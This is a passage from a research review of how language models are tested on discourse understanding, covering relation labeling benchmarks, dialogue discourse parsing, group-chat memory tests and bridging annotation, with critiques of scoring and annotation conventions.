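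It is also unclear what score a model would get without using the story. Guessing between two endings should give 50%, but Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, found that untrained models scored about 42% on a different entity-tracking test scored by probability, far above that test's nominal chance level. The length and frequency of the answer options affected the scores. The items with the most operations should have been the hardest, but they got the highest scores. She recommends running an untrained model first, which takes almost no compute.

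That problem is less likely with Drożdż and Heilbron's endings, which have the same wording apart from the containers. But in three of the 11 printed pairs, the wrong ending takes the object out of a container that the story never mentions. A model that preferred containers it had already seen would get those three right and, if it guessed on the rest, would score about 64%, which is too low to account for human-level scores on its own. The smallest Pythia model scored only 53.5%, which is within the margin of error of 50%, so it doesn't seem to have gained much from such cues.

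Drożdż and Heilbron compared how often people and models were wrong, but not what kinds of mistakes they made. Questions with two options allow only one wrong answer, and people's open answers were hard to sort into types because each story was different. If people mostly named the last container and models mostly named an object's earlier container, they could get similar scores despite reading the stories very differently.

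Drożdż and Heilbron don't claim that their results show human-level understanding of discourse. They cite Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who found that much larger models were worse than people at finding plot holes in stories, which depends on whether events fit together as well as on where things are.

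## Relations between sentences that the text leaves unstated

A reader can know where every object in a story is without knowing why anything happened. To test whether a model can infer an unstated link, such as that Mary fell because Kim pushed her, researchers need correct answers. They get these from annotators, who write down the link that the author left out.

### How annotators label a missing link

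The best-known method comes from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles. When two neighbouring sentences have no connective between them, the annotators try to insert one that expresses the relation. They record the word and then choose a label for the relation. If no connective fits, they record that instead. Here is a causal example:

> Mary missed the bus. She overslept.

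"Because" fits between the sentences. "Then" doesn't, since Mary overslept before she missed the bus. The relation is therefore causal, and the second sentence gives the cause. The text describes the events in reverse order, so the reader has to know that oversleeping makes people miss buses. Here is a temporal example:

> Kim locked the classroom. She walked to the bus stop.

"Then" fits here, but "so" and "because" sound odd, since locking a door is no reason to walk to a bus stop. The relation is temporal, and readers infer the order because writers usually describe events in the order they happened.

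"Kim pushed Mary. She fell" is harder to label because both "so" and "then" fit between the sentences. Penn annotators can record two relations for such a pair, but a test that accepts only one answer can't use it fairly. Bu and colleagues excluded every pair with more than one label from DiscoTrack. That rules out pairs like Kim and Mary's, which they use to illustrate both cause and sequence in time.

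Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson published in 1988, covers the whole document. Annotators divide the text into units, roughly one per clause, and join neighbouring units with a relation. They then join the resulting groups to one another until a single tree covers everything. They also mark which part of most pairs is central and which is supporting detail. Kim and Mary's story could have this tree:

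> [ (Kim pushed Mary. + She fell.) + (Jamie called the school, + and the nurse came.) ]

All three joins are causal, and the outermost one links the whole accident to the whole rescue. Penn-style annotation would link "She fell" to the sentence about Jamie, but its annotators do not go on to join larger and larger groups. Annotators therefore have more to do under the theory than under the Penn method.

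### Seventeen labels for six theories

Corpora that follow different theories use different labels, which makes it hard to train or test one system on all of them. The corpora in the DISRPT competitions had about 350 labels. Some tidying had reduced these to 191 by 2023, but the theories' labels still barely overlapped, so the organisers merged them into 17 for 2025 (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025, *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*).

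Eight of the 17 relations have fairly familiar names: causal, temporal, purpose, condition, contrast, concession, explanation and alternation. The other nine are elaboration, conjunction, reformulation, comment, attribution, query, frame, mode and organization.

In Bu and colleagues' definitions for DiscoTrack, a "conjunction" adds a further point, an "elaboration" adds detail to something already introduced, a "frame" sets the scene, and a "mode" describes how something happens.

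The 2025 competition used relation data from 38 corpora in 16 languages. Systems received pairs of units that annotators had already linked, so they had to name the relation between the units but not build trees. Each team had to submit a single model for all the corpora, with at most four billion parameters. The best system, DeDisCo, averaged 71.2% accuracy.

*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a common set of relations. It proposes 17 labels, the same number as the benchmark, but different ones. It merges contrast and concession into a single label, "adversative", and treats "causal" and "explanation" as members of one larger family. A model could therefore understand how two sentences are related and still choose a label that the benchmark counts as wrong.

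### DiscoTrack's three relation tasks

The table gives three models' English scores on the relation tasks, followed by GPT-5's averages over all the languages in each task.

| | Name the relation | Mark connectives | Supply a missing connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-XL, zero-shot, English | 2.6 | 0 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot, English | 33.4 | 47.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, few-shot, English | 41.4 | 52.7 | 24.4 |
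| GPT-5, zero-shot, English | 45.8 | 47.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5, few-shot, English | 40.2 | 47.2 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot, all languages | 48.0 | 39.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5, few-shot, all languages | 38.4 | 42.9 | 23.3 |

Only GPT-5's averages are reliable enough to compare across languages, because the other four models have exactly the same printed scores for naming relations in Italian as in Thai, which is almost certainly a copying error.

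**Naming the relation.** Bu and colleagues write that the model sees the whole document along with the two stretches of text, but the prompt they print omits the document. If they used that prompt, the task tests whether a model can relate two nearby stretches of text, not whether it can follow a document.

In one of their examples, both halves of the relation are in the same sentence. It describes how artificial twine ended a boom in sisal, a plant fibre, "and" how the city of Mérida then slowed down. The correct label is causal, but "and" marks the link only weakly, so the reader has to infer the cause.

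The prompt also tells the model to ignore the direction of the relation, so a model that treated Mary's fall as the cause of Kim's push would still get full marks for answering "causal". Asking which event was the cause would better test whether the model had understood the story.

**Marking connectives.** The model receives one sentence and has to put brackets around its connectives. In "If you prefer larger cupcakes, then add a half a cup", from a recipe, these are "if" and "then". The task is difficult because the same word can be a connective in one place and not in another. The "and" in "Kim and Mary" joins two names, while the "and" in "and the nurse came" joins two events.

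Finding connectives such as "because" tests grammar and annotation rules more than discourse tracking, but it counts as much as any other multilingual task in DiscoTrack's overall average. GPT-5 scored only 39.6 on it without examples. The best trained system in the 2025 competition had an average F1 of 81.5 on a similar task with different data. A model that writes fluent essays can surely use "because" correctly, so most of GPT-5's errors probably come from unfamiliarity with the annotators' rules for which words count.

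In one task, which follows the Penn method directly, the model sees two stretches of text and picks the connective that a person would insert between them, or answers that none fits. For "The French then moved" and "to capture Mexico City", the correct answer is "in order". GPT-5 averaged 11.7 without examples and 23.3 with them. Much of the gain came from Chinese, where its score rose from 12.6 to 39.8.

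These scores are low even compared with weak models. In English, mT0-XL scored 18.6 without examples, only six points below GPT-5's best result. It beat GPT-5 in German and Polish, probably by repeating one common answer. Bu and colleagues don't report the score a system would get by always giving the most common answer in each language, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-5's 23.3 reflects understanding.

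People also did worst on this task, which Bu and colleagues attribute partly to subjectivity. "Kim pushed Mary" and "She fell" could be joined by "so", "then", "as a result" or "and", and a reader who chose any of them would have understood the passage. Bu and colleagues mention no credit for synonyms, so the score seems to depend on matching the word a particular annotator wrote down. Scoring the relation itself would be fairer.

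### Cause or explanation?

GPT-5's most common mistake in naming relations was to answer "explanation" when the correct label was "causal". It did this 222 times without examples.

The benchmark distinguishes why something happened from why somebody believes it happened. "Mary fell because Kim pushed her" gives the cause of the fall, so the benchmark labels the relation causal. "Mary must have fallen, because her coat is muddy" gives evidence that she fell, so the benchmark labels it an explanation.

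A model that confused "causal" with "explanation" would be misreading the text, but the definitions in the prompt don't separate the two clearly. "Causal" covers a unit that shows the cause or result of a situation, while "explanation" covers a unit that gives a reason or justification for what the other unit states. The push is a cause of the fall, and in ordinary English it is also the reason for it, so someone who had read only the prompt could choose either label.

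Bu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 recognises relations that "because" can express, but doesn't distinguish the two kinds well. Li and Carenini found the same confusion in GPT-5-mini. Most of the 222 answers are therefore better evidence of a disputed or poorly explained label than of a failure to recognise the link. Researchers could test this by asking the model in plain words whether the push made Mary fall.

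But this dispute can't explain GPT-5's overall score. The task has 6,000 items, 500 in each of 12 languages, and GPT-5 got about 3,100 wrong. The 222 disputed answers are about 7% of those errors, and accepting all of them would raise its score only from 48.0 to 51.7.

GPT-5 also often confused "conjunction" with "elaboration" or "temporal", in both directions. Adding a detail is hard to distinguish from adding a further point. Li and Carenini report that GPT-5-mini confused elaboration with conjunction too, and that DeDisCo's developers found the same pattern in their system. DeDisCo was trained on many thousands of labelled examples, so part of the difficulty must lie in the labels. GPT-5-mini also chose "elaboration" too often. It is the most common label in the data, so overusing it would cause fewer errors than overusing a rare one.

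### BeDiscovER: prompted models against trained ones

Li and Carenini built a broader benchmark, BeDiscovER, from 52 existing datasets in 16 languages, with about 30,000 test items. They presented it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, but the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. In its five tasks, models interpret the words "just" and "otherwise", put events in order, name discourse relations, restore the order of shuffled sentences, and link the turns of a dialogue. They ran each model three times on every task and averaged the results.

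The relation tests used the DISRPT 2025 data so that prompted models could be compared with the systems from the competition. The table compares GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort with DeDisCo, the best of the trained systems.

| Theory that the annotators followed | GPT-5-mini | DeDisCo |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Discourse Treebank | 47.4 | 79.0 |
| Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) | 46.6 | 64.9 |
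| Enhanced RST, a recent extension | 36.0 | 71.8 |
| ISO, an international standard | 56.8 | 72.0 |
| Discourse dependencies | 51.2 | 77.2 |
| SDRT, used here mainly for dialogue | 37.9 | 83.0 |

DeDisCo led by 15 to 45 points despite having fewer than four billion parameters. But it had trained on labelled examples from most of these corpora, an advantage over GPT-5-mini, which received no worked examples.

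None of these scores measures only how well models infer unstated links, because the data mix relations that have a connective with relations that don't. Li and Carenini divide the results by theory, language and corpus, but not by whether a connective is present. The Thai corpus consists largely of relations with a connective, and on it DeDisCo scored 97.1 and GPT-5-mini 64.9, the best result for each in any language. The Nigerian Pidgin corpus has few connectives, and their scores there were 59.9 and 36.9. Missing connectives probably make the task harder for both kinds of system, although the two corpora also differ in language, genre and annotation rules.

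### Working out when things happened

BeDiscovER's questions about time use real news reports. Each item marks two events in a report, and the model must classify one as happening before, after, during or at the same time as the other, as including it, or as none of these. The TimeBank-Dense dataset covers events in the same or neighbouring sentences, while the hand-annotated part of TDDiscourse covers events that are further apart.

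In one of the distant pairs, a report begins with a retired Hungarian astronaut who is "leaving" for the United States to start a new career. After a sentence about the company he has set up with an American astronaut, the report says that he will "move" to its American headquarters. The correct answer is that the two events are simultaneous, but the reader has to notice that they are parts of one relocation. "Before" is also defensible, because people leave one place before they settle in another.

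| Test | GPT-5-mini | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events, nearby sentences | 43.4 | 70.2 |
| Order of events, distant sentences | 36.7 | 57.9 |
| Date arithmetic | 88.2 | – |

The date questions are different because they contain all the facts needed, so the model only has to calculate. One asks when a war ended if it started in 360 BC and lasted eight years. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the date questions ranged from 49.8% for those about durations to 99.8% for those about schedules.

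GPT-5-mini scored 88 on the date questions and 37 on the news reports, so its trouble with news reports isn't a general inability to reason about time. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the date questions have indisputable answers, while annotators' agreement on the distant events was a kappa of 0.69. GPT-5-mini could usually tell whether one event came before or after another, but it did badly when events overlapped or one contained the other. The prompt also told it to answer "none" if it was unsure, so caution may have lowered its score.

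Fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.9 on the distant events, the highest of any trained system. The same model scored 26.8 without fine-tuning in a 2025 test. Training on labelled examples therefore more than doubled its score. Trained systems also outscore prompted ones in the relation task.

### Taking away the text in between

Li and Carenini also ran the event questions with only the sentences that contain the two events. For events in nearby sentences, removing the other text raised most scores by two or three points. GPT-5-mini went from 43.4 to 45.2, so the surrounding text seems to have been mildly distracting. For distant events, removing the text in between lowered scores by two to nine points. GPT-5-mini had one of the largest drops, from 36.7 to 27.9, which suggests it was combining information from several sentences, although not very successfully. In the astronaut example, the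 sentence about the company explains why the two events belong together.

This result is somewhat uncertain because the captions on the two detailed sets of scores reverse the conditions. If the captions are right, removing text helped with distant events too. But they are probably swapped, since the main results list 36.7 for GPT-5-mini, and Li and Carenini write that those results come from full documents. If the captions are swapped, not every model followed the pattern, as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did almost four points better without the intervening text.

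Sentence ordering needs no relation labels, because the model only has to put a text's shuffled sentences back in order. GPT-5-mini fully restored 75.7% of very short everyday stories, compared with 89.1% for the best trained system. But GPT-5-mini never fully restored a text of more than 17 sentences.

### Weak inference or unfamiliar rules?

Prompted models may trail trained systems because they are bad at inferring how sentences are related, or because they infer the relations well enough but fail to predict which label the annotators would choose. The evidence on relation labels mostly favours the second explanation.

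The prompt for BeDiscovER's relation task lists the 17 labels without defining them, so a model has to guess what "mode", "frame" and "organization" mean. Annotators learn the meanings from a manual and from practice, and a trained system learns them from examples.

Li and Carenini's own test of the word "otherwise" shows how much this can matter. Annotators had sorted its uses into four functions, with a high agreement of 0.87. Two of the functions are hard to separate from their definitions alone. A "consequence" is what would happen if the first statement didn't hold, and an "argumentation" is an undesirable outcome that following the first statement would avoid. "We must call the nurse. Otherwise, Mary will get worse" fits both. GPT-5-mini's accuracy depended heavily on how much the prompt explained:

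| What the prompt contained | Accuracy on "otherwise" |
|---|---|
| Names of the four functions | 35.5% |
| Names and definitions | 43.9% |
| Names, definitions and one example of each | 71.8% |

The model and the sentences were the same each time, so the 36-point difference can't come from better inference about unfamiliar texts and must come mostly from learning what the labels mean. With 17 labels the effect could be smaller. DiscoTrack's prompt defines its labels, yet GPT-5 scored only 45.8 in English, about the same as the 47.1 that GPT-5-mini scored without definitions on BeDiscovER's English relations. One-sentence definitions evidently aren't enough, and GPT-5 did worse with the few examples that Bu and colleagues added.

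The Thai items contain connectives such as "because", so a reader hardly needs to infer the relation. GPT-5-mini still got about a third of them wrong, while DeDisCo missed almost none, probably because it had learned which label the Thai annotators gave to each connective.

GPT-5-mini also did unusually well on the corpora that researchers have used most. Its best English scores were 69.3 on the RST Discourse Treebank and 63.6 on the Penn Discourse Treebank, compared with 58.5 or less on every other English corpus. Both consist of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and researchers have written extensively about their labels. The high scores could come from the model's familiarity with the labeling rules, from its having seen some of the answers in training, or from the clear prose of a newspaper.

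If the trained systems' lead comes from learning rules, it should shrink where they have few examples to learn from. In English, with about 134,000 training examples, DeDisCo led GPT-5-mini by 31 points. It led by 8 points in Basque, with about 2,500 examples, and by 13 in Czech, with about 1,000. But in Italian, it led by 31 points with fewer than 1,000 examples. DeDisCo trained on all the languages together, so it may have learned Italian labels partly from other corpora that follow the Penn method.

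Comparing two sets of labels on the same texts gives mixed results. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists two English collections, GUM and GENTLE, that each have annotations in both the Penn style and Enhanced RST. On GENTLE, which includes unusual genres such as legal writing and poetry, GPT-5-mini scored 47.7 with Penn-style annotation and only 25.1 with Enhanced RST, while DeDisCo scored 67.3 with Penn-style annotation and 68.3 with Enhanced RST. The texts were the same, so GPT-5-mini's drop must be related to the annotation, but the two methods select different pairs of units, and some pairs may be harder than others. On GUM, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher with Enhanced RST (50.8) than with Penn-style annotation (47.4).

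In most of the corpora, annotators disagree with each other less often than the models disagree with them, so the models' errors can't be explained mainly by the labels being matters of taste. Kappa between annotators was 0.77 to 0.83 for Penn-style relations in GUM and 0.84 for Thai, though a few corpora were much less reliable, with 0.56 for Basque and 0.31 for one collection of English texts. Li and Carenini warn that agreement is an imperfect stand-in for human scores, partly because the annotators used the original labels instead of the 17 merged ones. Merging labels can only remove disagreements, so raw agreement on the 17 should be at least as high.

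But agreement between trained annotators shows only that people can learn the rules, not that a reader who had never seen the manual would choose the same labels. DiscoTrack's two annotators beat GPT-5 at naming relations when given the same information as the models, which is some evidence that GPT-5's inference is weak. The evidence would be stronger if Bu and colleagues had reported how much experience the two had with this kind of annotation.

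Eichin and colleagues gave 23 language models whole documents and trained probes to predict the relation between two units of text from the models' attention scores, which measure how strongly each word draws on the words before it. The probes' average accuracy was in the same range as the 47.9% of a system built for the task, and it rose with the size of the language model. This suggests that models hold information about discourse relations that direct questions may not reveal. However, a probe can compute part of the answer itself, as Liu's experiment with the bAbI stories showed for the locations of objects.

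The results on distant events are the best evidence that models are weak at inference. GPT-5-mini scored only 36.7, even though "before" and "after" are clear without an annotation manual. But some of the difficulty comes from labels such as "simultaneous", whose boundaries annotators had to agree on. Fine-tuning teaches both the annotation rules and the skill of inference, so it can't show which one a model lacked.

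A better test would score relations without a connective separately, give the model a definition and an example of every label, and accept any label that a trained annotator had chosen for the pair. For "Kim pushed Mary. She fell", both "temporal" and "causal" would then be right, while "contrast" would be an error that missing definitions couldn't explain.

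## Links between speakers' turns in dialogue

In an article, a sentence usually connects to the one before it. In a group conversation it often doesn't, because several people are talking and each may be replying to something different. Suppose Kim, Mary and Jamie exchange these messages after the accident:

| Turn | Speaker | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kim | Did anyone call the nurse? |
| 2 | Mary | Has anyone seen my coat? |
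| 3 | Jamie | I rang the school ten minutes ago. |
| 4 | Kim | It's on your chair. |
| 5 | Mary | Thanks, I see it. |

Two threads overlap, one about the nurse and one about the coat, so turn 3 replies to turn 1 and turn 4 replies to turn 2. Jamie never says "yes", so a reader has to infer that ringing the school was a way of calling the nurse. "I" means Jamie in turn 3 and Mary in turn 5. "Your" in turn 4 means Mary, although Jamie spoke just before. A system that took turn 4 as a reply to turn 3 would conclude that the coat is on Jamie's chair.

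### Drawing the links

Researchers who annotate conversations often use Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, which Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides set out in 2003 and which builds on Kamp's theory. Like Rhetorical Structure Theory, it covers a whole text, but *eRST* (2024) explains that it allows more than one relation between units and lets links cross. Each link can be written as a triple of the turn, the earlier turn it responds to, and the relation:

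- (3, 1, question–answer pair)
- (4, 2, question–answer pair)
- (5, 4, acknowledgement)

The first two links cross. Turn 2 starts a new thread, so it has no link to an earlier turn.

Drawing these links automatically is called dialogue discourse parsing. It is one of the five tasks in BeDiscovER, and Li and Carenini test it on three collections of typed conversation.

**STAC** contains chat between people playing *The Settlers of Catan*, a board game in which players trade resources. *Uncovering the Potential of ChatGPT for Discourse Analysis in Dialogue* (2023) lists 1,062 dialogues for training and 111 for testing. In one excerpt, a player asks whether anyone has clay, three others say no, and the first player's "oh well" links back to all three answers.

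**Molweni** (2020) comes from a chat forum where people help one another with the Ubuntu operating system. It has 9,000 dialogues for training and 500 for testing, and it uses the same set of relations as STAC.

In the 509 Minecraft dialogues that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) describes, an Architect who can see a target structure but can't build it instructs a Builder who can. The links include the Builder's actions as well as the messages. In one excerpt, the Architect asks the Builder to remove a brick from the edge, the Builder takes one from a corner, and the Architect's next message links to that action as a correction.

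Annotators agree more about which turns are linked than about how they are related. On STAC their kappa was 0.72 for links and 0.58 for relations, and on Molweni it was 0.91 and 0.56. Li and Carenini give no figure for the Minecraft data.

Some links are unconvincing despite high agreement. In the Molweni excerpt that Li and Carenini print, a helper tells another user to read some instructions, then finishes the sentence in their next message: "before you start mucking around in system files". The annotation links that second message to the user's original problem, four turns earlier, so a model that linked it to the first half of the sentence would be marked wrong.

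### Two scores

The link score is an F1 that counts a link as right if it joins the right pair of turns. The full-structure score is an F1 that also requires the right relation. Suppose a system produces these triples for the messages about the nurse and the coat:

- (3, 1, comment)
- (4, 3, explanation)
- (5, 4, acknowledgement)

Two of the system's three links join the right turns, so its link score is 67. Only the last link also has the right relation, so the system's full score is 33. The system missed that Jamie was answering a question, and it put Mary's coat in the wrong conversation thread.

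*Uncovering the Potential of ChatGPT for Discourse Analysis in Dialogue* includes a simple baseline that links every turn to the one before it and gives every link the most common relation. On the STAC excerpt with the clay, this baseline would score 38 for links, because three players answer the same question. On the Minecraft excerpt it would score 92, because the two participants mostly respond to each other's last move. One excerpt from each dataset is too little to estimate the baseline's overall scores, but the difference suggests that link scores should be interpreted quite differently on the two datasets.

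### Feeding a model its own links

Li and Carenini use incremental prompting, which builds the structure one turn at a time:

1. The model receives the earlier turns, the links it has already produced and one new turn.
2. The prompt lists 16 possible relations, without defining them, and asks for the new turn's links.
3. A program adds the model's answer to the list of links.
4. The process repeats with the next turn.

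The model never has to produce a whole graph at once, but its mistakes stay on the list of links it receives for later turns. If it wrongly links turn 4 to turn 3, that link will be in its input at turn 5.

The table gives results from November 2025. The trained system is the fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 from *Llamipa* (2024), except on Molweni, where it is a fine-tuned T0 model. The third row shows GPT-5-mini's scores when the program supplied the annotators' earlier links instead of the model's own.

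| | STAC, links | STAC, full | Molweni, links | Molweni, full | Minecraft, links | Minecraft, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.9 | 10.3 | 49.7 | 13.9 | 56.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.0 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 30.2 | 66.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, correct earlier links | 67.0 | 39.9 | 59.2 | 31.5 | 69.1 | 46.3 |
| Trained system | 77.5 | 60.7 | 83.4 | 60.0 | 88.3 | 79.5 |

These trained systems don't have the best reported scores. *Improving Dialogue Discourse Parsing through Discourse-aware Utterance Clarification* (2025) lists a fine-tuned T5 model that scored 78.4 and 62.8 on STAC and 87.1 and 62.0 on Molweni.

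The prompted models did much better when they reasoned before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 13.2 for full structure on STAC without reasoning and 29.8 with it. Incremental prompting alone doesn't guarantee a good result. GPT-4o mini scored 10.3 with it, well below the 25.3 that an older version of ChatGPT reached in an earlier study with a carefully designed prompt.

Newer evidence is consistent with this. *DraDDP* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on group dialogues with video, and all scored far below specialised parsers, especially when scoring required the correct relation. But these models also date from 2025 or earlier, so how well the strongest current models identify such links remains unknown.

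### Where the errors arise

Dividing the full score by the link score gives the share of correct links that also have the right relation. On STAC this share is 59% for GPT-5-mini and 78% for Llama 3. If GPT-5-mini kept its own links but named relations as accurately as Llama 3, its full score would rise from 39 to about 52. If it had Llama 3's links but named relations as accurately as it does now, its score would rise to about 46. On the Minecraft data, the same calculations give about 60 and 42, respectively. Naming the relation therefore accounts for more of the gap between the two models than finding the earlier turn, as we would expect from models' trouble with relation labels in written text.

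Giving GPT-5-mini the correct links for earlier turns raised its full score on STAC and Molweni by only about one point. The gain should have been much larger if errors mainly spread from one turn to the next, so most of its mistakes there must arise separately at each turn.

On the Minecraft data, correct links raised the full scores of both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by 14 points, more than the modest improvement Li and Carenini describe in general. Link scores hardly moved (GPT-5-mini gained under three points and DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one), so nearly all of the gain came from naming relations.

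The annotators' links may have served as worked examples. *Nebula* (2024) reports that the Minecraft dialogues follow a regular pattern of arcs, each made up of an instruction, discussion of it and the Builder's actions, with a "narration" link leading to the next arc. A model shown a few correct arcs can copy this pattern, but a model shown its own wrong labels may repeat them. Researchers could test this by showing the model its own links together with correct links from a different dialogue. If the score rose by as much as it did with the annotators' links, the examples would explain the gain.

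Even when given the correct earlier links, GPT-5-mini scored 33 points lower than Llama 3 on the Minecraft data, probably because Llama 3 had trained on dialogues of the same kind.

Length also affects scores, even in these short conversations. Averaged over the three collections, GPT-5-mini scored about 70 for links and 38 for full structure when one to four sentences came before the new turn. Scores stayed fairly stable up to 16 sentences, then fell sharply. Li and Carenini think the model relies mostly on nearby sentences, which works until a reply responds to something further back.

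### Questions about a year of group chat

Other tests ask questions that a reader can answer only by combining turns, without asking about the links themselves. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one such test, EverMemBench, which uses chats from five fictional workplace projects. Each project has three group chats, about 38 participants and roughly 10,000 turns (about 845,000 tokens) over a simulated year. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages from a plan that fixed who did what and when.

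The benchmark has 2,400 questions. Hu and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the chats. They then checked that each remaining question could be answered from the marked turns but not from any other part of the chats, and had people review the results.

Some questions can be answered with one fact, such as the link to a person's final version of a document. The multi-hop questions require several facts. For example, to answer "What task did the owner of Task A receive next?", a model has to identify the owner and then follow that person through other threads, possibly in another group. The duration questions are about how long something took, such as the number of days from a task's start until the team archived it.

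Each model answered twice, once with the entire chat and once with only the turns that contain the evidence.

| Model | One fact, whole chat | One fact, evidence only | Multi-hop, whole chat | Multi-hop, evidence only | Duration, whole chat | Duration, evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 98.1% | 26.5% | 88.4% | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.6% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 98.0% | 7.0% | 60.0% |
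| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 96.2% | 0% | 37.4% | 1.7% | 34.0% |

(The paper's abstract says that multi-hop accuracy is 26% even with the evidence supplied, but its detailed results show that 26% is Gemini's score with the whole chat.)

Hu and colleagues attribute the multi-hop failure to integration rather than recall. The evidence-only scores complicate that explanation, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini combined the facts well when given the right turns. But choosing those turns is part of integration, since whoever gives a model the message that assigns Task A and the later message to the same person has already linked the two. The experiment therefore can't separate failing to find a turn from failing to see that it belongs with another.

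Duration questions stayed hard even when models had the evidence. Participants announce that a task is finished before it is, or mention archiving it on a nearby date, so a model has to decide which message marks the real start or end. Llama 4 Scout scored low on multi-hop questions because it often refused to answer when the evidence looked fragmented.

Accuracy also fell as the evidence spread across more groups. Averaged over all models and settings, it was 54.5% for questions involving one group, 33.6% for two and 19.7% for three.

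EverMemBench mostly names the people in its questions, so it does little to test how models interpret "I" and "you". *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes first-person questions whose answer depends on which group member is asking. It tests memory systems, which store a conversation and retrieve parts of it for a model, here GPT-5. The best system got 46.0% of all questions right and 42.3% of the multi-hop ones. The best result on first-person questions was 46.9%, which one memory system and a plain search by similarity of meaning both reached. These scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that a retrieval-based system had failed to answer.

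### Links or questions

A link test can penalise harmless errors that a question test does not. If a system labels Jamie's reply as a comment instead of an answer, it loses credit on a link test but can still tell Kim that someone has asked for the nurse. If it makes the more serious error of attaching Kim's reply to the wrong turn, it loses credit on both tests, because it also gives the wrong answer to "Where is Mary's coat?"

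Questions also depend much less on annotators' conventions. A reader who has never heard of Segmented Discourse Representation Theory can check who took on a task next, whereas trained annotators reach a kappa of only 0.58 on STAC's relations. Because of this low agreement on relations, GPT-5-mini's link score of 66 is better evidence of how well it follows a conversation than its full score of 39.

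A link test shows more about where an error came from than a multi-hop question does, because it scores every turn. When Gemini gets a multi-hop question wrong, the score doesn't show whether it mistook the owner of Task A, overlooked a message or chose a task that came too late. The conversations also differ. STAC, Molweni and the Minecraft data record real people, who make typing errors and drop topics, while a model wrote EverMemBench's chats. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored best when using the whole chat, is from the same family as the model that wrote them. Hu and colleagues argue that their plan and their filtering of questions prevent this from giving it any advantage.

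Llama 4 Scout is the only model in these studies that was given both kinds of test. Li and Carenini report that it scored 57.7 for links and 13.7 for full structure on STAC, but one model's results can't show whether better linking leads to better answers. Molweni would suit a test of this because it includes both annotated links and reading-comprehension questions for its dialogues. Researchers could give a model each dialogue with and without the annotators' links and see whether the links improve its answers.

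## Bridging: new things understood through earlier ones

Readers who took Jamie's call to the school as an answer about the nurse had to connect the nurse with the school. The original story requires the same connection, because "the nurse came" is its first mention of any nurse.

Herbert Clark introduced the idea of bridging in 1975. In his account, a reader who meets a phrase like "the nurse" identifies which nurse the writer means by inferring a link to something earlier in the text. Levine and Zeldes note in *LLMBridge* that Clark's idea at first also covered references to the same entity, so working out that "the girl" means Mary would have counted. Researchers now usually call that coreference and keep "bridging" for links between different entities.

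### Needing an antecedent, or only being related to one

Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *GUMBridge*, contrast these two passages:

- She likes the house because the windows are large.
- I went to the United States last month. My first stop was Washington, DC.

Ina Rösiger, who built one of the main bridging corpora in 2018, distinguished referential bridging from lexical bridging. In referential bridging, the reader needs the earlier phrase to know what the later one refers to. If a text mentions a house and then "the windows," the reader needs the house to know which windows the writer means. In lexical bridging, the two things are related, but the later phrase can stand alone. Washington is part of the United States, but "Washington, DC" would mean the same city if the text had never mentioned the country.

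The distinction matters for testing because a program with a good dictionary of parts and wholes could find many lexical links without following the text. Only referential bridging requires a reader to interpret one phrase through another. The older English corpora differ in which kind they include:

| Corpus | Texts | Kind of bridging | Cases | Cases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISNotes | 50 *Wall Street Journal* articles | Referential | 916 | 22.7 |
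| BASHI | 50 other *Wall Street Journal* articles | Referential | 459 | 7.9 |
| ARRAU | News, dialogues, spoken stories, medical and art-history texts | Both | 5,512 | 15.8 |
| GUMBridge | 24 genres | Referential | 5,698 | 19.6 |

ARRAU's annotators looked for pairs of mentions linked by one of a fixed set of relations, such as possession or set membership. This made the task more definite but also included pairs like Europe and Spain, and researchers have criticised the corpus for marking too many pairs as bridging. The ISNotes and BASHI annotators instead considered how familiar an entity was to the reader when it first appeared, and marked it as bridging only if the reader could identify it through something earlier in the text.

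ISNotes still has almost three times as many cases per 1,000 tokens as BASHI, although both corpora cover the same newspaper and the same kind of bridging. Articles in one newspaper are unlikely to differ that much, so the gap probably comes from differences between the annotators. Levine and Zeldes think that several older corpora leave out many real cases. The best evidence is GUM, the collection they used to build GUMBridge. An earlier release of GUM had 8.2 cases per 1,000 tokens, and the new annotation has more than twice as many, even though the earlier figure included lexical bridging.

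### Three questions and eleven types

The annotators of GUMBridge, released in December 2025, asked three questions about each new entity:

1. Can the reader identify the entity, or infer what it is, at its first mention?
2. Does this depend on a different entity that the text has already mentioned? If so, which one?
3. Does one of four exclusions apply?

The exclusions remove entities the text has mentioned before, things readers already know ("the world"), phrases that contain their own antecedent ("the nurse at the school"), and phrases with a possessive that refers to the antecedent ("the school ... its nurse"). "The nurse" in Kim and Mary's story passes all three questions.

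Some of the exclusions are conventions that a careful reader wouldn't guess. Levine and Zeldes give the example "Catherine and Henry had their wedding last week. The bride was very beautiful." A reader uses the wedding to work out who the bride is, but this doesn't count as bridging because the bride is Catherine, whom the text has already mentioned.

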